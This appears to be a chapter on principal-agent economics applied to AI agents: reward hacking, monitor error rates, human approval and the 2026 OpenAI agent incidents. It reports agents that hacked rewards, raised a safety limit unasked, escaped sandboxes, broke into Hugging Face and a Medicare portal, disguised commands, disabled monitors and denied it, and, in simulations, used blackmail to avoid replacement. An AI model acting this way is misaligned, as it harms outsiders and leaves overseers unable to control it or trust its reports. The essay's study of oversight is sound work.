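### The multitask problem in training

Holmström and Milgrom's multitask problem also applies to software agents. If an employer rewards only the part of a job that she can measure, her agent will neglect the rest. The software counterpart is reward hacking, in which an agent earns the reward without doing the intended task.

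Suppose the developer trains the mowing agent in a simulator. The agent earns one point for each kilometre mown and loses five whenever the camera shows a person within fifty metres of a running drum. On a day with 20 kilometres to mow and nine walkers, each proper stop reduces the distance mown by 0.2 kilometres.

| Behaviour | Distance mown | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops for every walker | 18.2 km | 0 | 18.2 |
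| Never stops, with the camera facing the road | 20 km | 45 | −25 |
| Never stops, with the camera facing the hedge | 20 km | 0 | 20 |

Training on this score favours an agent that turns the camera towards the hedge. A larger penalty for violations would not help, because the camera would still record none. The agent need not intend to deceive anyone, since the score rewards turning the camera more than it rewards stopping.

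The economists' remedy of a fixed wage suits software agents less well. It can work for people because they will do a reasonable amount without a bonus, but a model learns nothing from training that gives every attempt the same score. The developer has to improve the measurement instead, for instance by using the simulator's record of where the walkers were. The developer can also take the camera out of the agent's control, much as a firm gives one task to the operator and another to the mechanic.

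### Do conflicting goals matter?

LaCroix claimed that, among people, conflicting incentives are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem. He thought software was different because it has no values of its own and nobody can specify its objective completely. A badly specified objective can therefore create the problem.

A conflict of goals is not necessary for a software agent to act wrongly, just as it is not for a person. An agent with a perfect objective can still mow a blind bend because nobody told it about the running club. With people, a conflict is also not sufficient, because a principal with full information can tie pay to correct conduct. Such a contract does not work on software that has no use for pay, so full information then protects the principal only if she sees the wrong action early enough to block it, or can correct the model before it acts again.

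Rauba and colleagues would dispute the idea that software has only the goals its makers gave it. They cite simulations reported by Anthropic, an AI developer, in which models from every developer tested sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. Researchers had constructed the conflict, so the results show that such behaviour is possible but not how common it is. Where a goal comes from matters to the contractor, because the developer may be able to find a badly written reward by reading it but cannot find an unwritten goal that way.

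### Actions that nobody thought of

More generally, a theory built for employers and employees may not show how dangerous software agents are. Most of its models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, even if she can't see which one it chooses. Few include an agent more capable than the principal, and most assume that somebody can enforce the contract. Their conclusions can also change when a single assumption changes, as happened with the manager's risk reports once he had to pay to learn the risk.

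A simple model can be useful even when its conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions. The multitask model exposes a fault in the mowing agent's training score that the developer could easily have overlooked, but only after somebody has thought of turning the camera.

Suppose the agent, which can order spare parts, discovers that weedkiller is cheaper than mowing, and buys enough to poison the ditches. An economist who had listed its possible actions as mowing, stopping and skipping a verge could not have predicted this. Adding weedkiller to the list would give the right prediction, but an economist who knew to add it would already be aware of the risk and have little need for a model.

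The contractor can protect itself without predicting the weedkiller if it lets the agent order only from a list of 40 approved parts, rather than buy anything nobody has forbidden. Economists have studied arrangements like this, in which the principal pays no bonus and only chooses which actions to allow. They assume in their models that the agent cannot get around the restriction, but the contractor has to test whether that is true of a software agent.

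## How software agents are monitored in operation

Even with a list of approved parts, the mowing agent can do harm with its remaining permissions. Suppose a depot manager tells it to get mower 7 back to work. The mower is in the yard because its guard has gone 200 hours without a check. The agent can edit the maintenance system, so it raises the limit to 300 hours, and the system releases the mower. Nobody asked for that change, and the guard is still worn. To keep the mower in the yard, the contractor needs a record of the edit, a program that raises an alert about it, a person who reads the alert, and someone with the power to act on it.

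### The record

If a log entry gives only the new limit an agent set, a reviewer can see what the agent did but not whether the manager had asked for it. The reviewer also needs the manager's instruction, the agent's earlier steps, the permissions it had and, where the developer makes it available, the reasoning the model wrote before it acted. These records can contain passwords and customers' addresses, so a firm has some reason not to keep them or share them with an outside investigator.

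The record is also much less useful if the agent can change it. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its agents had weakened systems for monitoring them and that one had denied doing so, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*. Overseers therefore need to check an agent's account of its work against independent records. The maintenance system could, for example, send a copy of every change to a computer that the mowing agent cannot reach.

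### The automated monitor

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a working monitor. Claude Code is a software agent for programmers that edits files and runs commands on their computers. It used to ask the user before most actions that could change something. In auto mode, a second model makes most of those decisions. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead unchecked, and so do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and reverse. The monitor checks everything else before it takes effect. It first decides quickly whether to allow the action, leaning towards blocking. If the first decision is to block, the monitor reasons at length before making a final decision.

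The monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the text the agent has read. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the monitor to make a bad decision. Leaving out the text the agent has read protects the monitor from instructions a stranger has planted in a web page. But without that text, if the agent cancels job 123, the monitor can't check whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

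The monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees. It let through nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor had detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. It could let through the change to mower 7's limit for the same reason, because "get it back to work" sounds like permission for whatever gets the mower moving.

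A monitor can also read the model's reasoning, which may reveal a bad plan before the agent acts on it. This depends on the model continuing to write out its reasoning in a form others can follow. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its new model was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight. The model still appeared to struggle to conceal the reasoning it needed for complex tasks, but OpenAI called the decline in monitorability serious.

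In its safety overview of Astra, OpenAI reported a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which the model received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Astra may well behave better, or the monitor may miss more of its misbehaviour. If a monitor caught 80% of the older model's misbehaviour and only 40% of Astra's, the flags would halve even if both models misbehaved equally often. The flag counts are hard to interpret without a separate measurement of how much the monitor misses.

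The monitor also does delegated work, so somebody has to check it. *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) models a supervising agent that needs a reason to monitor carefully. A monitor that has finished training may not respond to rewards, so the practical alternative is to plant harmful actions and count how many it misses. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports such a test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the monitor, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo kept some of the attacks secret from Anthropic, so the improvement probably wasn't limited to examples Anthropic had studied.

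### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the contractor's agents take 1,000,000 actions a month, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It produces 90 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 is real. At five minutes each, reading them all would take about 840 hours, or roughly a month's work for five people.

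A monitor that caught every harmful action would add only ten true alerts. For half the alerts to be true, the contractor would have to cut false alarms to about one in 11,000 harmless actions. The table compares several monitors on the same million actions, assuming that Anthropic's measured error rates would hold for mowing.

| Monitor | Harmful actions caught | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
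|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Anthropic's quick first stage alone | 93 | about 85,000 | 0.1% |
| Anthropic's two stages together | 83 | about 4,000 | 2% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1%, but checks only the 50,000 riskiest actions | 90 | 499 | 15% |

Anthropic's second stage removes about 81,000 false alerts but also dismisses ten harmful actions that the first stage had caught. The last row assumes that all 100 harmful actions are among the 50,000 that run a blade near people, spend money or change a safety setting. If the contractor defines that group badly, the monitor won't check the harmful actions left out of it.

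The contractor can also make false alerts less disruptive. In auto mode, a blocked action does not normally go to a person. The agent receives a refusal with the reason and usually finds a safer way to do the job. The software stops the agent and asks the user only after three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session. If no user is available, it ends the session. If the monitor blocked the change to mower 7's limit, the agent might book a guard check instead, and a mistaken refusal would delay it by a few seconds. But a manager who hears only about the third refusal in a row won't learn that the agent tries to change safety limits once a day, so somebody should still count the refusals.

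### What a check is worth

In the inspection game, most of the value of an inspection came from deterrence. Without deterrence, checking an action pays only if

chance of harm × detection rate × loss > cost of the check.

One action in 10,000 is harmful here. If a check detects 80% of harmful actions in time to stop them, and each one that goes ahead costs $50,000, the contractor should pay at most 1/10,000 × 0.8 × $50,000 = $4 per check. Automated review at five cents an action is well below that limit. Having a person check all one million actions a month at $10 each isn't worthwhile, because it would cost $10 million to prevent $4 million of losses.

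The calculation changes once a program selects the actions that a person examines. In the first row of the table, about one alert in 112 is real, so checking an alert is worth about $357. The contractor would spend $50,000 a month on automated review and about $101,000 on human review. This would prevent 72 of the 100 harmful actions and save $3.6 million.

Some actions justify a human check even without an alert. If a possible loss of $50,000 justifies spending up to $4 on a check, a wrongly raised safety limit that could cost $5 million justifies up to $400 at the same chance of harm, so a person should review every such change. A contractor that bears only a tenth of the $50,000 loss and ignores harm to outsiders would spend at most 40 cents on a check.

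Finding a fault in one copy of the agent can lead the developer to correct it in every copy, a benefit the formula leaves out. Some checks are therefore worthwhile even when they come too late to stop the action being checked.

### How people approve and interrupt agents

A detection rate of 80% is optimistic for people who approve requests all day. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission requests. That alone does not prove carelessness, because most of the requests are probably harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks.

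To test how well people notice danger, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers, who were told only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while the automated monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests. Adding the testers' refusals to the monitor's blocks would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. At a detection rate of 13.6%, a check of every action is worth at most 68 cents, down from $4.

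Anthropic sells this product and had decided to make the monitor the default, so an independent replication would be valuable. The testers were also working on somebody else's project in a test environment, and people protecting their own company's database might read more carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Data from real use suggest the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users were not randomly assigned to the two modes and a model did the grading.

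People seem to exercise more judgement over plans than over single commands. The depot manager may be better off answering one question about mower 7, such as whether to check the guard today or send another mower, than approving 60 separate steps. But he would be approving only the plan, which might not include the change to the limit.

Experienced users supervise agents differently from new users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on millions of interactions, found that new users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced did so in more than 40%. The rate at which users interrupted it also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users appear to watch for trouble instead of approving every step. This takes less attention, but it works only while they are watching, and the agent's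 longest stretches of work nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45.

### Review capacity at a software company

The same shortage of attention limits the review of finished work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer asked its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target after ten months. By then AI had written about 90% of the changes, and the number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many changes to review.

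| Share of changes | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The total number of changes tripled and the share without any human review rose from 11% to 32%, so roughly nine times as many changes received no human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, and approved about twice as many without comment. As with the owner's 94 approved mowing plans, nobody can tell from the record whether a silent approval followed a careful reading.

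The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. He and colleagues took this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warned that these measures miss some defects and are a poor guide to how easy the code will be to maintain. Some of the lost human review may have been unnecessary. But the company's target was based on the number of completed changes, which would have been just as high if reviewers had stopped reading them altogether.

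### Masking

Good results after checking can also hide an agent's poor performance. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) calls this masking and measures it by dividing the success rate after correction by the agent's own success rate.

In one worked example, an agent gets about 667 of 1,000 outputs right, and a checker finds and corrects 70% of the 333 mistakes, so the principal receives 900 correct outputs. The masking index, which is the success rate the principal sees divided by the agent's own, is 0.90/0.667, or 1.35. The agent's success rate therefore appears 35% higher than it is. If the principal removes the checker after seeing 90%, the success rate will fall to 67%.

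A better checker can hide a larger decline in an agent's accuracy. If the checker catches 95% of mistakes, an agent that is right 90% of the time delivers work that is 99.5% correct, and one that is right only 60% of the time still delivers work that is 98% correct. The second agent makes four times as many mistakes, but a manager who sees only the finished work would hardly notice.

The remedy is to record what the agent produced before anyone corrected it, and to use that record to decide how much freedom the agent should have. Counting corrections understates the agent's mistakes, because the checker misses some. In Azevedo's example the checker corrected 233 mistakes and missed another 100, so the count of corrections would suggest that the agent was right 77% of the time, which is too high. The contractor can estimate the true number of mistakes by dividing 233 by the checker's 70% catch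 rate, but it needs somebody to re-examine a random sample thoroughly to learn that rate.

Only the delivered work matters to a customer as long as the checker stays equally good and can keep up with the agent. Azevedo calculates that if an agent is right 55% of the time and a checker catches 65% of the mistakes in what it reviews, the checker must review at least 85% of the outputs to raise the success rate to 80%. An agent that suddenly doubled its output could easily overwhelm the checker. This arithmetic does not depend on Azevedo's simulations. His evidence, however, comes from those simulations and one partly reconstructed workflow, so it does not show how much masking occurs in real companies.

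### The power to stop

Suppose a reviewer reads the alert about mower 7 and sees that nobody authorised the new limit. To keep the mower in the yard, she needs permission to suspend the agent and a working control that also covers any other agents it has started. She also needs to know where her authority ends and whom to call at that point. OpenAI faced this question after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

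She may also be asleep when an alert arrives. If it comes at two in the morning and she reads it at eight, an agent that acts every ten seconds will have taken another 2,160 actions. For serious alerts, the software should therefore pause the agent until she replies, much as an automatic stop would have halted JPMorgan's traders. Pausing for all 9,999 false alerts a month would stop the mowing, so the contractor has to reserve pauses for a few kinds of action, such as changes to safety limits.

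Suspending the agent doesn't undo what it has done. The maintenance system still shows 300 hours, and mower 7 may already be on the road under someone else's control. The reviewer needs the old limit from the record and the power to call the mower back.

### Searching old records

If the monitor misses something, a complete log at least lets the contractor look for it later. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reports that OpenAI is doing this with the help of its own models, reviewing about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data for possible incidents in which agents acted against people's intentions. The work uses around 7,000 specialised processors and costs more than $500,000 a day. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about cybersecurity incidents involving its agents.

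People could not have read that much themselves, since it would fill roughly 17 trillion pages if it were all plain text. A later review can use a better monitor than the one running at the time, and it can reveal an intrusion that an organisation never noticed, but it cannot prevent what has already happened.

The cost of searching the contractor's log of what its agents did depends partly on what the firm is looking for. If the log has a separate field for changes to safety limits, a clerk can find them all in a few minutes. To find everything the agents did that nobody wanted, the contractor would have to pay for a model to read the whole log and for people to check what it flagged.

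## The OpenAI agent incidents of 2026: who noticed and who was told

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This led OpenAI to search its old records, where it found another break-in, at a statistics website run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble more than six weeks before the Hugging Face breach. In the Medicare case, nobody seems to have noticed anything for almost two months, and the news then took more than five weeks to get from OpenAI to the Australian prime minister's office.

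### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

The main source for what OpenAI's staff knew is the technical report OpenAI published in August 2026. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off some of their safeguards and relied on a sealed test environment, or sandbox, to keep them off the internet. The agents could still use a shared internal store of software packages.

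In May, agents in training runs began leaving each other notes in this store, asking for files they needed but could not access. By 26 May, some of them had used the store to get onto the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed both the notes and the forbidden internet access. OpenAI did not say which team this was, whom the team told or what anyone decided.

On 27 June a security tool reported unusual scanning of the internal network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package store to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The diagnosis was correct, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

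The agents overloaded the store, and it failed late on 4 July. Responders who investigated the next day found an unauthorised account and other signs that the agents had gained administrator control. They took the store offline that day and replaced it with a more restricted version. OpenAI told the software's maker on 6 July about the flaw the agents had used, and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. OpenAI's responders had identified the agents' message board eight days before they took the store offline, but according to OpenAI, the board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent to leaders" responsible for detecting and responding to incidents.

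Within about a day of the restart, agents had reached the internet again through a different weakness and set up a new message board. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked it whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI made the connection only after an alert on 19 July about activity on its own systems led investigators to files the agents had left on an outside service. The files contained Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them, and that the name of an OpenAI server had come up in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its agents' involvement on 21 July.

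### Why the evaluations continued

The on-call staff had some excuse on 27 June, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack things. Suppose agents get out of their sandbox in one run out of 100 of either kind, hacking test or spreadsheet task, and that this always sets off the alert. If half of all the other hacking tests also set it off, an alert from a hacking test has only a 2% chance of being serious. If one in 1,000 harmless spreadsheet tasks sets it off, an alert from a spreadsheet task has a 91% chance. But besides the alert, the staff had found agents using a message board that no ExploitGym task called for.

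Stopping that run might not have prevented the breach, since the attack came from runs that OpenAI launched from 7 July onwards. The decision to restart probably mattered more. By then responders had found and closed one way out, and they treated the episode largely as a software fault. They handled that fault well, and the software's maker heard about it within a day or so. But the agents still had the same reasons to look for another way out. Many of them had tasks that nobody could solve as intended. No model had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198.

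The warning in May may have been the most valuable, because OpenAI could still have changed what the agents were learning. The model behind most of the attack trained while agents had the message board and internet access. OpenAI later found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply over one of its training runs. If the team's observation had reached the people running the training, they could have stopped rewarding the behaviour.

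Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, quote the company's concession that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, writes more bluntly that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs. Sabin's description fits 27 June better, because it took no hindsight that day to see that agents meant to work alone were working together, even though nobody could yet have predicted the attack on Hugging Face.

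### Employees who warned about monitoring

The New York Times reported in late September that two employees had emailed top OpenAI executives months before the attack (reprinted in DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*). They worried that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said no additional security measures followed.

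OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting safety issues. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" and said OpenAI had slowed some development and was strengthening security in research and testing. He did not dispute the exchange of emails in his published reply.

The employees spoke anonymously, and the newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright, but its reporters had seen the messages. Selection is a harder problem, because executives of a large company receive many warnings, and after a disaster reporters look for the ones that came true. These employees had not predicted an attack on another company, but they had pointed to a specific weakness that OpenAI later confirmed. The company's report says its monitoring of models' reasoning had concentrated on internal coding work rather than on research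 runs, such as the ones that led to the attack.

A clearer reporting line would not have helped these two employees, because the executives had received the warning and answered it. According to the same article, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not closely involved.

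Outside researchers also had trouble reporting flaws to OpenAI. In July the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into its systems. Stuckey wrote to Hacktron's researchers that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths, though he later apologised and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a security research non-profit, reported a flaw that could expose a user's private chats. He used the official programme, but OpenAI fixed the flaw only after he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly, so a researcher without those contacts might have waited longer.

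### The outside review by METR and Redwood Research

OpenAI also let outsiders examine the Hugging Face attack. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they received more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. This was far too much for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable.

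They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring program worked so they could fool it, and were less interested in stealing answers. OpenAI, by contrast, described agents looking for solutions online. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would do little to stop an agent that is trying to deceive the scorer.

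The two reports also differ on how far investigators can trust the records. METR found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, an agent had disguised some of its commands, always on a small scale. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts at disguise it had observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if they refer to different copies of the record, but then anyone investigating the next incident needs to know which copy to use.

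#### How independent was it?

METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI chose the dates the review would cover. It could remove any information that was not already public, except the general scope and terms of the review. The reviewers' private report quoted agents' reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI allowed 30 such quotations in the published report. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the reviewers changed some of the emphasis and tone in response. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

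The reviewers themselves made the frankest criticism of the review's independence. In a footnote, they said they knew their work might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in future, and that this had influenced some of their judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. They stood by their substantive conclusions. They were better placed than the Gujarat auditors whose clients paid them, because they had no fee to lose. But they wanted companies to keep giving them access, which a company can withhold as easily as a fee.

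The review's scope was a larger limitation, because it excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for fixing the problems. The reviewers could describe the agents' behaviour in detail, but they did not check who at OpenAI had known about it, so the account of what staff saw in May, June and early July still depends on OpenAI's own statements. That account is more believable because it embarrasses the company, but OpenAI could have admitted some missed warnings and left out others.

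In late September, another group of engineers and researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had also tried to message Claude, Anthropic's model, and had used other AI models to get past a website's bot checks, according to DT Next. METR had warned that its data did not capture all of the agents' activity.

### The Medicare breach

The Medicare breach happened on 18 June US time, or early on 19 June in Australia. An OpenAI agent was researching medical spending as part of an internal test. When the public statistics portal blocked its access to some information, the agent got around the restriction and read files that were not public. The portal held combined figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and the Australian government said the agent had not accessed personal information, according to AP's *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*.

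OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August while reviewing past runs. Information Age reconstructed the following weeks from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. The table breaks down the 92 days between the breach and the day the prime minister's office heard about it.

| Stage | Australian dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
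| OpenAI had not recorded the breach | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI knew but had not told Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| The agency had OpenAI's email but had not confirmed the flaw | 10 to 15 September | 5 |
| The agency had confirmed the flaw but not briefed the minister's advisers | 15 to 17 September | 2 |
| The minister's advisers knew but the prime minister's office did not | 17 to 19 September | 2 |

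OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 92 days and the government for nine. The split between the first two stages is approximate, because OpenAI may have found the breach some days before 12 August.

#### Twenty-nine days at OpenAI

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had waited 29 days because it wanted "to understand more of the facts" before it spoke to those affected, Information Age reported. He apologised, called the company's response "not good enough", and said it had learned that it is better to notify people even with partial information.

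Early accounts of an incident often change, which is one reason to wait. In September Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the agent's contact with three other government websites appeared to be "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But the timeline from November shows that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them.

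But OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August and the details later. The weakness in the portal stayed open for 34 days after OpenAI recorded it, and anyone else who found it in that time could have used it. The extra investigation did not spare the Australians much work either. AP reported that the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing on 22 September, 12 days after the email.

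OpenAI also sent the email to an address where members of the public report security flaws. Outside researchers usually write there when they notice a weakness, but OpenAI was reporting that its own agent had already exploited one. The staff who sort public tips had no particular reason to expect such a message. Kwon agreed with a suggestion that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

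#### Nine days in the Australian government

The email arrived at 2:42 on a Thursday morning. Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare's payments and the portal, found it in a daily check of the inbox at 2:12 the next afternoon. They began testing the claim on Monday. On Tuesday they confirmed the flaw, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's digital intelligence agency) and took the portal offline. They rated the incident's impact "low".

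On Wednesday officials decided to inform the office of Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, at a regular catch-up the following day. In response, she asked for an urgent formal meeting. On Friday one of her staff read that OpenAI had begun publishing reports of such incidents, and wanted to know whether the company was about to announce this one. Her office told the prime minister's office on Saturday.

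The government's AI Safety Institute also heard on Saturday, after someone in Gallagher's office asked whether the agency had involved the institute. Garrett McDonald, the agency's head of cybersecurity, replied that his agency had concentrated on verifying and fixing the flaw, and offered to contact the institute the following week. The person in Gallagher's office suggested Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

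Nobody acted very unreasonably. Checking a stranger's claim before alarming a minister is sensible, and the portal was offline about four days after someone first opened the email. Most of the delay came from treating a message about a breach as routine post, and then from waiting for a weekend and a regular meeting to pass.

#### What "low impact" measured

The agency's rating described the damage, and was probably right on that measure. Marles himself later called the impact relatively minor. But he also said this was the first time an AI agent was known to have gained unauthorised access to the Australian government's systems. A scale that measures only damage gives an everyday flaw the same rating as the first incident of a new kind.

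OpenAI had made a similar judgement about a German website. Reuters reported in early September that OpenAI's agents had taken over the site, a dormant wiki, in the spring, and that company officials had known and chosen not to disclose it. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, the company said the episode did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. OpenAI accepted in its August report that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.

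One remedy is to add a question to the form asking whether anything like this has happened before, and to send every report that answers "no" to executives, whatever the damage. If an agency rated 400 incidents a year as low and four of them were of a new kind, its executives would have to read four extra reports.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's most important change is in how it responds to alerts. It has extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to research runs, and it aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something concerning. The most severe alerts go, at any hour, to someone on call who can end the experiment. If the teams cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

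On 27 June the staff seem to have applied the opposite rule and let the run continue because nobody had shown that it had to stop. The new rule favors people outside the company when there is doubt. It will also interrupt some harmless experiments, and researchers with deadlines will probably press for exceptions.

The two targets allow roughly an hour between detection and a pause. In July the agents took almost 13 hours to go from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level control in several parts of the company's infrastructure. If the monitor had recognised the activity when it began, a pause about an hour later would have left the agents little time.

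OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is based on the company's own retrospective test, which METR and Redwood did not check. OpenAI had also studied the incident closely before the test, and a monitor is more likely to catch an attack its designers already know about than a new one. OpenAI did receive alerts in time, 14 days and six days before the breach. Another alert a day before it would have helped only if the person on call had stopped the run.

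There is already evidence that the new measures have gaps. In September OpenAI disclosed that its latest model had got past new safeguards and reached the internet, and that a review had found other cases nobody had detected at the time, as DT Next reports. The company paused training of its most advanced models. It then announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, its newest model, because its researchers had raised security concerns. OpenAI responded very differently to those researchers than to the two employees who had emailed executives before the attack, though by September politicians and reporters were also watching.

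#### Triggers and decision rights

OpenAI had promised other parts of the plan but had not finished them by August. It was still developing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, with a response for each level of severity. Its examples included attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. Staff had seen both by 27 June, so a list like this might have required the on-call staff to escalate instead of leaving the decision to them.

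OpenAI also promised to decide who may pause an activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Companies often give more thought to who can stop an activity than to who can restart it, and in this case the restart on 7 July caused the damage.

OpenAI was slow to stop everything. It decided to shut down ExploitGym on 20 July, but it took until 23 July to report that all work with the family of models responsible had stopped. On 29 July it shut down another version of the model, which it had overlooked. It is now building software that can find and halt every evaluation of a given type at once.

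#### Deadlines for disclosure

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers cases where a model acts against people's intentions. Any employee may flag a case. OpenAI then aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a little more investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases have no fixed timetable.

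These targets are much faster than OpenAI's past practice. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* shows that on 25 May, 114 days before publication, OpenAI learned of several of the six cases it released with the framework. OpenAI called its earlier disclosures "ad hoc" and said it had often waited until it could collect several cases in one report, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

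But cases that may require OpenAI to notify someone outside the company go on the track without a deadline. The Medicare breach would probably have gone there. The public could therefore learn within days that a model had invented earnings figures, but wait months to learn that one had entered a government's computers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Kwon told the inquiry OpenAI now notifies affected parties immediately and keeps them updated. That closes part of the gap, but OpenAI still decides when it knows enough to call something a breach.

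OpenAI also decides which cases to publish. Employees' reports go to its senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. An employee who had spotted the German wiki could now insist that someone consider it. If the leaders decided against publishing, she would be in the same position as the two employees with the emails.

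### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Other developers have had similar incidents. Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed that their models escaped from test environments and attacked outside systems without the companies' knowledge, according to DT Next. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic, Meta and the developer Moonshot AI disclosed incidents months after they happened.

OpenAI has the most known incidents, but it has also been searching its records on an enormous scale, and a company that doesn't search will have few incidents to report. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and now a critic of the company, blamed the incidents on very bad security and careless training at OpenAI, but said its competitors were not much better.

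At the Australian inquiry, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had looked for unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found none. He said it would tell the authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner" if it did find a case. Anthropic had disclosed earlier incidents months after they happened, which is consistent with Orr's statement if the company took months to discover them and then reported them quickly.

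To compare the companies, an outsider would need to know when each incident happened, when the company discovered it and when it told those affected. Even with these dates, a company can look more prompt than it was. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the same day that it connected its agents to the breach, but its staff had first seen agents on the internet in May.

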